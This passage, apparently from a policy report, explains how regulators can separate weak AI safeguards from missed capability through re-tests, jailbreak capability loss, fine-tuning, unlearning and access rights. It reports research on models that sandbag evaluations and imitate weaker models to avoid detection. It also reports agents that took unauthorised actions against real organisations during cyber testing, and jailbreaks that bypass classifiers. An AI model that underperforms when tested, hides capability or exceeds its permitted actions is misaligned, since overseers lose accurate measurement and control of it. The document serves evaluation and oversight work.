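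Scoring answers on how specific and convincing they are is much better than counting non-refusals, but it doesn't measure capability. An answer can be specific, convincing and wrong, and a language model grading it may lack the knowledge to detect the error. Souly and colleagues also deliberately chose easy questions, ones that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. A product with a full score would have very weak safeguards, but we still wouldn't know whether it could help with anything hard.

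### The loss of performance under a jailbreak

Souly and colleagues also noticed that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable. Later researchers call this the "jailbreak tax". In terms of the bypassed score, *B*, and the unsafeguarded score, *U*, it is

loss = 1 − *B*/*U*.

If a model solves 50 tasks without safeguards and 40 after a bypass, the loss is 1 − 40/50, or 20%.

The loss is hard to measure because models often refuse tasks whose answers nobody can safely check. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless tasks. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to decline multiple-choice biology questions and school mathematics problems, then applied up to eight jailbreaks and compared the answers with those of the original models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the mathematics problems to sound sinister,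 so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse most of them.

The losses ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Several jailbreaks worked on Claude, two of them in more than 99% of cases, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of how much it damaged the answers. The least damaging jailbreaks restored nearly all of the original performance, so the damage must have come mainly from the other jailbreaks and not from the training to refuse. Nikolić and colleagues also found no sign that larger models lost less. Llama 3.1 lost about as much with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion.

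In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported the opposite trend for newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly biology. They tried ten ways of prompting with each jailbreak and kept the best result. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. The percentages for each test in the table come from the paper's accuracies.

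| Test | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6: normal → jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 → 39.1 | 39% | 92.4 → 87.3 | 6% |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 82.2 → 55.1 | 33% | 89.9 → 87.8 | 2% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9 → 32.7 | 32% | 71.9 → 67.4 | 6% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 → 37.5 | 30% | 66.7 → 66.7 | 0% |
| Planning DNA cloning | 57.6 → 39.7 | 31% | 97.0 → 73.2 | 25% |

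When jailbroken, Opus lost very little on four of the tests and a quarter of its score on the fifth. It still scored higher on all five than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without a jailbreak.

The two studies used different models and mostly different jailbreaks, which may explain why they disagree. Many of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study disguise the request, and weaker models often could not understand the disguised requests, so more capable models had an advantage. The jailbreaks that reduced performance most in the 2025 study changed the instructions substantially. If a change makes the question itself less clear, a stronger model may not do much better. Neither study shows that every future jailbreak will cause little capability loss in every future model.

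The Anthropic results are also limited because the researchers tested only their own company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat the classifiers that currently protect those models. The strongest jailbreak in the study, however, got past the classifiers in 92–100% of attempts and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. The normal scores came from the ordinary models, which answered because the questions were harmless. Using those scores in place of *U* assumes that a jailbreak degrades dangerous answers as much as harmless ones.

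Jailbreaks may reduce capability more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 open-ended biology tasks in which it used tools and delegated work to other agents. It scored 58.6% normally and lost an average of 40% of that score under nine jailbreaks, with losses ranging from under 2% to 76%. The researchers had to adapt jailbreaks designed for single questions, and they think a determined attacker might adapt them better. But capability thresholds for cybersecurity concern long tasks of this kind, so a loss of a few percent on multiple-choice questions doesn't reliably predict the loss a regulator will see in a hacking exercise.

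Published losses are also calculated in different ways. Nikolić and colleagues counted only the cases in which the jailbreak worked. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks without safeguards, and after a jailbreak it still refuses 20 and solves 36 of the other 80. Their method measures only the damage to the answers, so accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, a loss of 25%. The formula above also counts the 20 refusals, so *B* is 36 and the regulator's score falls by 40%.

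### What a regulator can infer from a bypassed score

In the earlier example, the threshold is 50 and the developer's score is 30. If the regulator scores *B* = 60, any damage the jailbreak did to the answers doesn't change the verdict, because it would mean the model is more capable than a score of 60 indicates and the developer's error is larger.

The loss matters a great deal when the regulator scores *B* = 40. Rearranging the formula gives *U* = *B*/(1 − loss), and the average losses in the Anthropic study lead to very different estimates:

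- with a loss of 7.7%, *U* is about 43, below the threshold;
- with a loss of 33.1%, *U* is about 60, above it;
- with a loss of 40%, *U* is about 67.

The estimate crosses the threshold once the loss reaches 20%, so a regulator that could choose the loss could determine the verdict. An average from another model or kind of task is not good enough, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* recommends testing specific combinations of models, jailbreaks and tasks.

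The regulator could roughly estimate how much the jailbreak reduces performance by running it on similar but harmless tasks. If the model solves 80 of those normally and 76 under the jailbreak, the loss is 5%, so a jailbroken score of 40 on dangerous tasks suggests a capability of about 42. This estimate assumes that the loss is the same on dangerous tasks, so it is too weak to support an accusation that the developer misjudged the capability.

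A low bypassed score does not show that the developer's assessment was correct. If the regulator scores *B* = 25, a loss of about 17% would put *U* at 30, the developer's reported score, while a loss of 50% would put it at 50, the threshold. If losses are shrinking, low scores will become more informative, at least on short questions.

The formula can also give a negative result. If *B* is 55 and *U* is 50, the "loss" is −10%. The difference may be due to chance or to too much help from the testers during the jailbreak. The testers may also have been less thorough when they measured *U*, in which case *U* is too low and they should measure it again.

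Refusals and the performance lost to jailbreaks both make a model look weaker than it is, so two scores can agree and both be too low. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 tasks, which puts it at the threshold. The developer tests the version that refuses 40 tasks, counts those as failures and reports 30. The regulator gets past the refusals with a jailbreak that lowers the model's performance by 40%, and also scores 30. The match doesn't show that either score is right, though the developer would naturally cite it as independent confirmation. To see the problem, the regulator would have to find the 40 refusals in the developer's test log.

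## Cases where safeguard and capability are hard to separate

A trained refusal or a filter hides a model's capabilities without changing them. Safeguard and capability are harder to separate when a tester changes the model while getting past its safeguards, or when the safeguard is a gap in what the model learned. In each of the six cases below, a regulator gets a higher score than the developer did and has to decide what that score is evidence of.

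### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a relatively small set of examples. Under Measure 5.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, safeguards should be robust under "adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. Appendix 3.2, on measuring capability, also lists fine-tuning as a method of elicitation. So if a regulator fine-tunes a model and its score rises from 30 to 60, the developer can call this an attack on its safeguards, while the regulator can call it a measurement the developer should have made.

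Both descriptions fit the Code's wording. A more useful test is whether the training removed a refusal or taught a skill. Suppose the testers train the model only to comply with requests about fraud, and it then solves hacking tasks it used to decline. The training examples contained no hacking, so the model already had the skill and the score of 30 was too low. If the testers instead used thousands of worked solutions to hacking exercises, the model may have learned to hack from them, and its new score is weak evidence of what the released model can do.

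When a jailbreak gets past a model's refusals, weak safeguards are often the right explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, reports the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in the model.

The amount of training is a further clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe that a hidden capability may come out with very little data, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. They propose a way to measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples:

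information absorbed = sum over all examples of (error on first seeing the example − final error on new examples)

"Error" here means how badly the model predicts the correct answer. The sum stays small if the model already knows the subject and only has to stop refusing, because it should soon predict new answers about as well as it ever will. If the model is still learning the subject, it keeps improving and the sum grows. Donoway and colleagues develop the measure using toy models. They also show that a single example can sometimes convey a whole rule, so a small training set doesn't prove that the training taught nothing.

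Skills that a model shows very rarely are harder to classify. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, count training as elicitation if it makes the model more reliable at something it could already do within a practical budget of attempts. Suppose a model solves an exercise once in 1,000 attempts, and training multiplies its odds of success by 1,100, so that it succeeds about half the time. Li and Liu would call this elicitation if 1,000 attempts were within the budget, even though it looks like a new skill. A developer that allowed only ten attempts before the training would almost certainly have seen no success.

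### Knowledge that the developer left out

A developer can remove texts about a dangerous subject from the training data, or try to make the finished model forget it, which researchers call *unlearning*. Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The Code lists filtering training data as a safety mitigation, although its example is about undesirable tendencies rather than dangerous knowledge.

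If filtering dangerous material out of the training data works, the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, so a jailbreak cannot retrieve it. The safeguard is then the same thing as the missing capability. A regulator that restores the knowledge through further training has added a capability, and the developer's low capability score was correct for the model it released.

Studies disagree about how much teaching this takes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without biology texts that could be relevant to weapons. The models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. Attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards, added after the main training, within several hundred steps.

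Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, obtained a much less favourable result for filtering alone. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to about a billion parameters. They then counted how much medical text an attacker needed before a model could predict new medical text as well as an unfiltered model could. These are the results for their largest models:

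| How the researchers kept medical knowledge out | Medical text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Masking individual medical words | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents and suppressing medical knowledge throughout training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the attacker use about 20 times as much text as filtering alone did. But that was still only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the models had originally trained on.

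O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the goal of predicting medical prose, which a model may partly achieve by picking up the style. Still, 0.10 million tokens is so little that the filtered model may already have had some medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi point out that a model can still learn some of the unwanted subject from the texts left after filtering.

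Unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after the main training, is closer to a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues also tested one such method, and it rapidly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on general encyclopedia articles. Those articles could not have taught the model the missing biology, and the filtered models learned none of it from them, so the knowledge must still have been in the suppressed model's weights. A developer that reports a suppressed model's low score as its capability has therefore misjudged the model.

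Sometimes a single result shows that both the safeguard and the capability assessment failed. A developer might rate its model below a threshold because the relevant knowledge was left out, and a regulator might then obtain that knowledge with an ordinary jailbreak and no further training. In that case, the safeguard failed because the claim about capability was false. This could matter for Claude Opus 5, because thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic deliberately avoided training the model on cyber-related tasks. To the extent that Anthropic's assessment relied on that choice, it could not dismiss a jailbreak that revealed top-level hacking skill as just a problem with refusals.

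### A model that underperforms on purpose

The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming in it, which researchers call *sandbagging*. For example, a helpful-only version might attempt every task in the developer's test but hold back and score 30. The regulator's testers, whose requests look like ordinary use, might later get a score of 60.

If a model underperforms when tested, the developer has misjudged its capability, even if the testers bypassed no safeguard. Nobody designed the underperformance to protect the public, and it might stop as soon as a real user asked for help.

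It is harder to say whether the developer was careless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those two. With up to 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the underperforming ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

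Reading transcripts helped little, partly because the underperforming models had learned to imitate a weaker one. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task worked much better, restoring full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability. Training the models only to stop refusing did not help. Taylor and colleagues even suggest that training against explicit refusals could accidentally produce hidden underperformance, so a developer who tests a helpful-only version may not get the true score.

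Fine-tuning on a few correct answers remains the most widely adopted method for eliciting sandbagged capabilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes a different technique but acknowledges that it requires access to the weights, and that anyone with such access can already use fine-tuning. A regulator with only a customer account may not be able to use either method.

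Developers do look for this problem. In Anthropic's account, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, another Claude model checked 1,000 transcripts from the company's dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. This is a sensible precaution, but Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that a model could pass the check by imitating a weaker model well. However, their models were directly trained to underperform, and a model that did so without such training might be easier or harder to catch.

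### A tester who divides the task

Another tester, a trained engineer, asks a product twenty questions, each harmless on its own, and gets correct answers to all of them. The tester then combines the answers into something dangerous. The product did not refuse any of the questions, and perhaps it had no reason to.

Because the engineer chose the questions and knew what to do with the answers, the result is weak evidence that the developer misjudged the capability. It is also weak evidence about most of the safeguards, since a filter that examines one request at a time had no reason to block any of them. Monitoring the whole account might have revealed a pattern.

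The seriousness of a finding depends on how much the model added to what the tester could do alone. The Code describes the risk of weapons and cyberattacks partly in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. It also lists human uplift studies, which can compare how people perform with and without a model. If engineers complete 50 of 100 tasks with a search engine and 55 with the model as well, the model has added 5. An increase from 5 to 40 among novices would be much more serious. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model probably adds little when it finds information through a search tool, because a person could use the same tool directly.

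People could still disagree about how much expertise it took to divide the task. A regulator could test this by giving the whole task to a helpful-only version of the model. If that version completes it, the model already had the capability, and dividing the task only bypassed the safeguards. If it fails, the engineer probably supplied what was missing, though the developer could fairly question whether the regulator had elicited the model's capabilities well enough to know.

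### New tools, more computing time or a better agent program

A regulator might re-test a model with an agent program the developer never tried, or allow it more attempts. An agent program is software that lets the model plan, run commands and check the results. Neither change bypasses a safeguard, so a higher score is evidence about capability. Whether the developer misjudged that capability depends partly on the conditions and date of the original test.

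Extra attempts alone can make an enormous difference. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

If a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts works is over 99%. A developer that reports 10% and a regulator that reports 99% may therefore both have measured the same model correctly, but disagree about how many attempts an attacker could make.

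Under the Code, developers should at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers and test the model with the tools it will have in expected use. A developer that tested its model without a web browser and then sold it with one would fall short. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports on models from 2025 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described elicitation methods. Google DeepMind, for example, reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. The other five developers, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, mentioned no elicitation methods.

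A better agent program released after the developer's test makes the model more dangerous in practice, but it doesn't make the test careless. Under the Code, developers should update their reports when extra tools or computing time materially change what a model can do. A developer that ignored the new program for six months would be at fault for that delay, not for its original test. People will disagree about how far ahead it should have looked, because a developer can expect agent programs to keep improving without knowing by how much.

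The program may also do the work itself, for example if it contains a ready-made attack tool that the model only has to start. The regulator can check by running the same program with a much weaker model. If the weaker model scores 55 and the re-tested model scores 60, most of the result comes from the program.

Safeguard and capability are harder to separate when a model can be given the information it lacks. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models answered well. A score from a test without reference material would therefore be a poor guide to the danger of a product with web search. None of the defences in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

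### A product that hands blocked requests to a weaker model

Some products, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of simply refusing it. The product's score then reflects the work of both models.

Suppose a filter diverts 80 of 100 hacking tasks from a strong model to a weak one. The strong model solves 16 of its 20 tasks and the weak model solves 20 of its 80, so the product scores 36. If the regulator counts every diverted task as a failure, the score is 16. Neither number measures how many of the 100 tasks the strong model could solve. If testers then get past the filter and score 70, the safeguard has failed, because it was supposed to keep the strong model from them. The developer has misjudged the capability only if it used 36 or 16 as its estimate for the strong model.

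Independent evaluators of Fable 5 have had to choose between these methods. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 64.9 on a general index of ability, with Claude Opus 4.8 answering the blocked requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so a mixed score on those subjects might be almost entirely Opus 4.8's.

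A regulator could also make the opposite mistake and blame the strong model for a dangerous answer that came from the weak one. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that the automatic system marks answers from the weak model and that developers can see which classifier blocked a request. Testers who keep these records can score the two models separately.

Safeguard and capability are harder to separate when the safeguard relies on a weaker model that turns out to be dangerous too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 on the grounds that Opus 5 is less capable in biology and cannot help a malicious user as much. If a regulator showed that Opus 5 could help just as much, the safeguard on Fable 5 would have failed because Anthropic had misjudged Opus 5's capability.

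### Removing an obstacle or adding ability

A regulator facing a new case could ask which would have changed the result, removing an obstacle or adding ability. This proposed rule has no standing in the Code or any other law.

If the score rises because the testers removed an obstacle, the model had the ability all along. The obstacle might be a refusal, the model's own underperformance or a limit of ten attempts in the developer's test. The regulator can compare the new score with the developer's claim. It should also ask who put the obstacle there, because getting past a filter on the product shows that a safeguard is weak, whereas a higher score after lifting a limit in the developer's test shows that the test was inadequate.

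If the score rises because the testers added ability, by teaching the model, contributing expertise or supplying a tool that does the work, then the score partly reflects what they added. The result counts against the developer's assessment only if the developer should have expected attackers to add the same thing.

The rule's weakest point is that a hidden capability can look the same as an absent one. Donoway and colleagues warn that testers may be unable to distinguish them by comparing only what models visibly do. The Code adds to the confusion by defining elicitation as work to "enhance" a model's capabilities so that developers can measure their full range, because "enhance" can suggest adding capabilities as well as revealing them.

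Testers can give the training or tools they used on the re-tested model to a comparison model that they know lacks the ability. If the comparison model improves just as much, the training or tools probably supplied the ability. But a suitable comparison model may not exist, and one that learns more slowly could improve less, making it seem that the re-tested model already had an ability it was actually taught. Without a good comparison, the regulator should publish the score with a full account of what its testers added, and should not yet accuse the developer of missing the capability.

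## How a re-test can tell weak safeguards from missed capability

A regulator can tell the two failures apart by running the same test four times, changing one condition each time. No law prescribes this comparison, but government testers have done parts of it.

In the earlier example, the test has 100 hacking tasks and the capability threshold, *T*, is 50. The developer's score, *D*, was 30, so it rated the model below the threshold and released it. The regulator now gives the same 100 tasks to:

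1. the deployed system, used as an ordinary customer would use it, which solves *S* = 3;
2. the same system after testers have bypassed its safeguards, which solves *B* = 25;
3. an unsafeguarded version of the model, which solves *R* = 31;
4. the same unsafeguarded version under the regulator's own protocol, which solves *U* = 60.

A test's protocol is its prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules. The regulator follows the developer's protocol in every run except the last. Run *R*, for "repeat", repeats the developer's test.

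Only the bypass changed between *S* and *B*, so it accounts for the rise from 3 to 25, and the safeguards were weak. The unsafeguarded version solves 6 more tasks than the bypassed product, which may still have refused some tasks or given worse answers because of the jailbreak. The difference could also be chance, since each score has a sampling error of 4 or 5 points.

The repeat score of 31 almost matches the developer's 30, so the developer seems to have reported its test accurately, and refusals had not lowered its score. But when the regulator changes the protocol, the same model solves 60 tasks. The developer's testing was too weak to show what the model could do, so the developer placed it on the wrong side of the threshold.

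The safeguards are weak and the assessment missed some of the model's capability, but the jailbreak revealed only the weak safeguards, which are the less serious failure. A regulator that stopped at *B* = 25 would have had no reason to doubt the assessment and would have ordered only stronger filters. The developer would have kept choosing its filters, customer checks and theft protection for a model it believed could solve 30 tasks.

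Without the repeat, the regulator could only compare 60 with 30, which would show that the developer's figure was too low but not why. The developer might have used a weak protocol, tested a version that refused, or written down the wrong number. If *R* had been 58, the developer's own protocol would have put the model over the threshold, and the regulator would know to look for refusals in the test log or a mistake in the report.

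### What other results would support

In each row of this table, *D* is 30 and *T* is 50.

| *S* | *B* | *R* | *U* | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 31 | 33 | Safeguards held; capability judged correctly |
| 3 | 25 | 31 | 33 | Safeguards weak; capability judged correctly |
| 3 | 5 | 31 | 60 | Safeguards held; capability misjudged because of weak elicitation |
| 3 | 25 | 31 | 60 | Safeguards weak; capability misjudged because of weak elicitation |
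| 3 | 25 | 58 | 60 | Safeguards weak; capability misjudged, probably because the developer tested a version that refused or made a mistake in its report |
| 29 | 30 | 31 | 33 | Almost no safeguards on these tasks; capability judged correctly |
| 3 | 55 | 31 | 33 | No finding until the regulator has explained the contradiction |

A regulator with only a customer account would miss the model's true capability if the true scores were *S* = 3, *B* = 5 and *U* = 60. Its testers would report that the product refuses nearly everything and resists jailbreaks, even though the model can do twice what the developer thinks it can. A finding that the safeguards "held" also means only that these testers failed to break them in the time they had.

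A bypassed score far above *U* should not happen, since the deployed system contains the same model. If it does, the cause may be one of the two already mentioned (too much help from the testers or a careless measurement of *U*), or the developer may have supplied an older or weaker model than the one on sale.

Scores close to the threshold need more tasks. If *U* is 52 on 100 tasks, the sampling error is 5 points and the model could easily be on either side of the threshold. With 400 tasks the error falls to about 2.5 points, which is small enough to show which side a model scoring 57 is on, but not one scoring 52.

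None of the four runs combines the bypass with the regulator's better tools, though a real attacker could use both. The bypass preserved 25/31, or about 81%, of the model's performance under the developer's protocol. If it preserved the same share under the regulator's, an attacker could solve about 48 tasks, nearly twice as many as *B* suggests. But jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks, so a regulator that wants this number should measure it with a fifth run.

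### Finding out what raised the score

The developer may object that a regulator with enough money can push up any score. The regulator can respond by splitting the change from *R* to *U* into smaller steps. Suppose that the developer allowed one attempt at each task. The regulator allows 20, and it also uses an agent program that someone published three months after the model's release:

| Protocol | Tasks solved |
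|---|---|
| Developer's protocol, one attempt | 31 |
| The same, with 20 attempts | 45 |
| 20 attempts and the new agent program | 60 |

These results make the developer look less at fault than a simple comparison of 31 with 60 does. It underestimated the model, but even in a thorough test with the software of the time, the model would have scored 45, still below the threshold. The new program then raised the score above the threshold, and the developer's fault, if any, was not updating its assessment. If the extra attempts alone had raised the score to 58, the developer could have found the capability before release. The regulator should also test the new program with a single attempt, because the program may help more when the model can try many times.

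Changes of this kind can affect scores substantially. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the usual caps on computing time changes both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US center now called CAISSI, tested a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Leaving out a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai, was enough to lower the model's scores on mathematics tests by 5–10%. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to rule out errors in its own set-up, which is one purpose of the repeat run.

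A different protocol can also lower a score. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model showed that it was competitive with leading American models, but V4 did worse on some of the tests CAISI chose. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

Committing in advance is harder for a regulator that measures *U*, because good elicitation means trying many methods and keeping the best. Some will score well by luck, so the best of 20 will probably look better than it is. The regulator can choose its method on one set of tasks and report the score on another. CAISI did this when it tested whether hostile text in emails and documents could hijack GLM-5.2. It used practice scenarios to pick the most effective attack, then measured that attack's success on new ones.

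Someone also has to check the transcripts for cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that finds the answer instead of breaking into the target has not shown that it can hack. If 12 of the 60 successes were cheating, *U* would be 48 and the accusation of misjudgment would no longer hold.

### The access a regulator needs

Testers need the developer's cooperation to measure *R* and *U*, but not necessarily access to the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues class the use of a helpful-only version with its classifiers disabled as black-box access, the shallowest level they describe, because testers still only send requests and read answers. If testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, they can more easily distinguish a refusal from a real limit on its capability.

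The regulator also needs the version the developer assessed. If the developer has updated its product since, *S* and *B* describe today's product, while *D* describes an older model. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to superseded models important for independently repeating tests.

To repeat the developer's test, the regulator has to know exactly how the developer ran it. Under the EU's code of practice, developers send the European Commission's AI Office a report that describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation for each relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples are too few to rebuild a test of 100 tasks, but the Office can ask for many more. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the Office to open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access to the model.

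When the European Commission requests access, it must state its purpose and reasons, which could determine which scores it obtains. Its implementing regulation of July 2026 limits access to what is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the Commission asks only to test resistance to jailbreaks, the developer could argue that the deployed product is enough. The Commission would have a much stronger claim to a version without safeguards if it also asked to measure capability.

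The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and volume. It would need them because the four runs take 2,300 attempts (one per task for *S*, *B* and *R*, and 20 per task for *U*), and each attempt at a hacking task may involve hundreds of messages.

### Does European law cover unsafeguarded versions?

Article 2 of the regulation gives the Commission employee-level access and prohibits constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation, but it does not mention versions of the model without safeguards.

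The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had asked for this in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). It welcomed the draft's long list of access types but warned that testing only the deployed product could miss the model's underlying capabilities. It wanted the text to make clear that the Commission could examine the model both before mitigation and with its guardrails in place.

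The European Commission adopted the list without adding this. It did include a requirement that independent experts declare their interests, which Uuk had said was missing from the draft. The Commission may have thought the general wording already covered unsafeguarded versions, or it may not have wanted to promise access to something a developer might not have.

The general wording gives the Commission a strong case. If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks, its refusals are surely a technical constraint that impedes a test of what it can do. If the developer's staff use a helpful-only version, employee-level access should include it. The developer could reply that trained refusals are part of the model and do not restrict the Commission's access to it. It could also say that the helpful-only version is a different model, which it never put on the market. These replies are weaker for filters,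 because filters run outside the model. The explicit wording that Uuk proposed would have avoided this dispute.

The EU's code of practice is more explicit. Under its Measure 3.5, developers give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their model's most capable version on the market. They also provide the corresponding version "with the fewest safety mitigations", such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

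However, Measure 3.5 does not give a regulator its own right of access. It binds only developers that have signed the code, and the safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Developers also set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and they need not provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. Still, an outside evaluator could measure something close to *U* and publish it, which would give the AI Office good grounds for asking to do the same.

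Developers have a legitimate reason to be cautious. In 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers. CyberScoop quotes AISI as calling this standard in its cyber testing.

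A developer could therefore reasonably insist that the Commission's testers use a sealed network. That would not hinder a capability test much if the network contained realistic targets. But if the developer insisted on keeping the filters on, the test could not show what the model can do without them.

### If no unsafeguarded version exists

Some developers may never have built a helpful-only version. The Commission can ask for access to what exists, but Article 2 does not expressly let it order a developer to train a new version. In that case, the Commission would have three ways to proceed.

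If the Commission's experts had the weights, they could retrain the model to stop refusing. Bowen and colleagues did this to Llama models with 55 examples. The experts should train the model only to comply, and on subjects unrelated to the test, so that the developer cannot say they taught it to hack. They would also need enough computing power to run a very large model, which is one reason to ask for access to the developer's hosting infrastructure. Article 2 does not expressly mention retraining, so the Commission should say in its request that it plans to do this.

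A simpler option is to switch off the filters, leave the trained refusals on and count how many tasks the model refuses. If it refuses 25 of the 100 tasks and solves 46 of the other 75, its capability under that protocol is between 46 and 71, so it could be on either side of the threshold. The testers can then try to jailbreak the model on the 25 tasks it refused. If it solves 14 of those, it can solve at least 60 in total, and the regulator has shown that the model is over the threshold without using a helpful-only version.

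This works only when the result is high. If the jailbreak produced 2 more successes instead of 14, the range would be 48 to 71, and the regulator still could not tell whether the safeguards were weak or the capability had been missed.

The third option is to use tasks that need the same skills but do not provoke refusals, as Bowen and colleagues did with chemistry questions. For example, testers can ask a model to find and exploit a flaw in a practice program that nobody uses. The regulator would have to show that the harmless tasks are as hard as the dangerous ones, and the developer would be sure to dispute that claim.

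### What government testers have done

American and British government testers already report capability and safeguards separately. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The capability gap was largest on software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models were therefore less capable and much easier to misuse, and testers could not have inferred either result from the other.

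According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights itself rather than using the companies' online services. The 94% figure therefore reflects the refusals trained into DeepSeek's model, not any filters DeepSeek adds to its own app.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 comes closer to the four-run comparison. For the capability tests, CAISI had the American models' filters and other outside safeguards switched off. For the safeguard tests, it used the public versions of several American models. It left the trained refusals on throughout, so its capability scores fall somewhere between *B* and *U*. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the scores were 21.4% for GLM-5.2, 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

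The safeguard results for GLM-5.2 depended on how CAISI worded the request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 of the V8 tasks with no stated malicious purpose. A regulator that tested only one of these kinds of request would have found either decent safeguards or none, depending on which it chose.

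CAISI mostly used different questions to test capability and safeguards, so readers cannot subtract one score from the other, as they can in the four-run comparison. CAISI's biology safeguard test also did not check whether the answers were correct. As with gpt-oss, people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can remove its safeguards, so *U* would be the better guide to its danger.

The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models, with their outside safeguards off, averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers needed no jailbreak, so their ordinary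 run was also a capability test, and *S* and *B* would have been about the same.

The joint assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on the V8 test, two weeks after CAISI reported 21.4%. Two government tests of the same model can evidently differ by a few points, so a regulator should not base an accusation on a gap that small.

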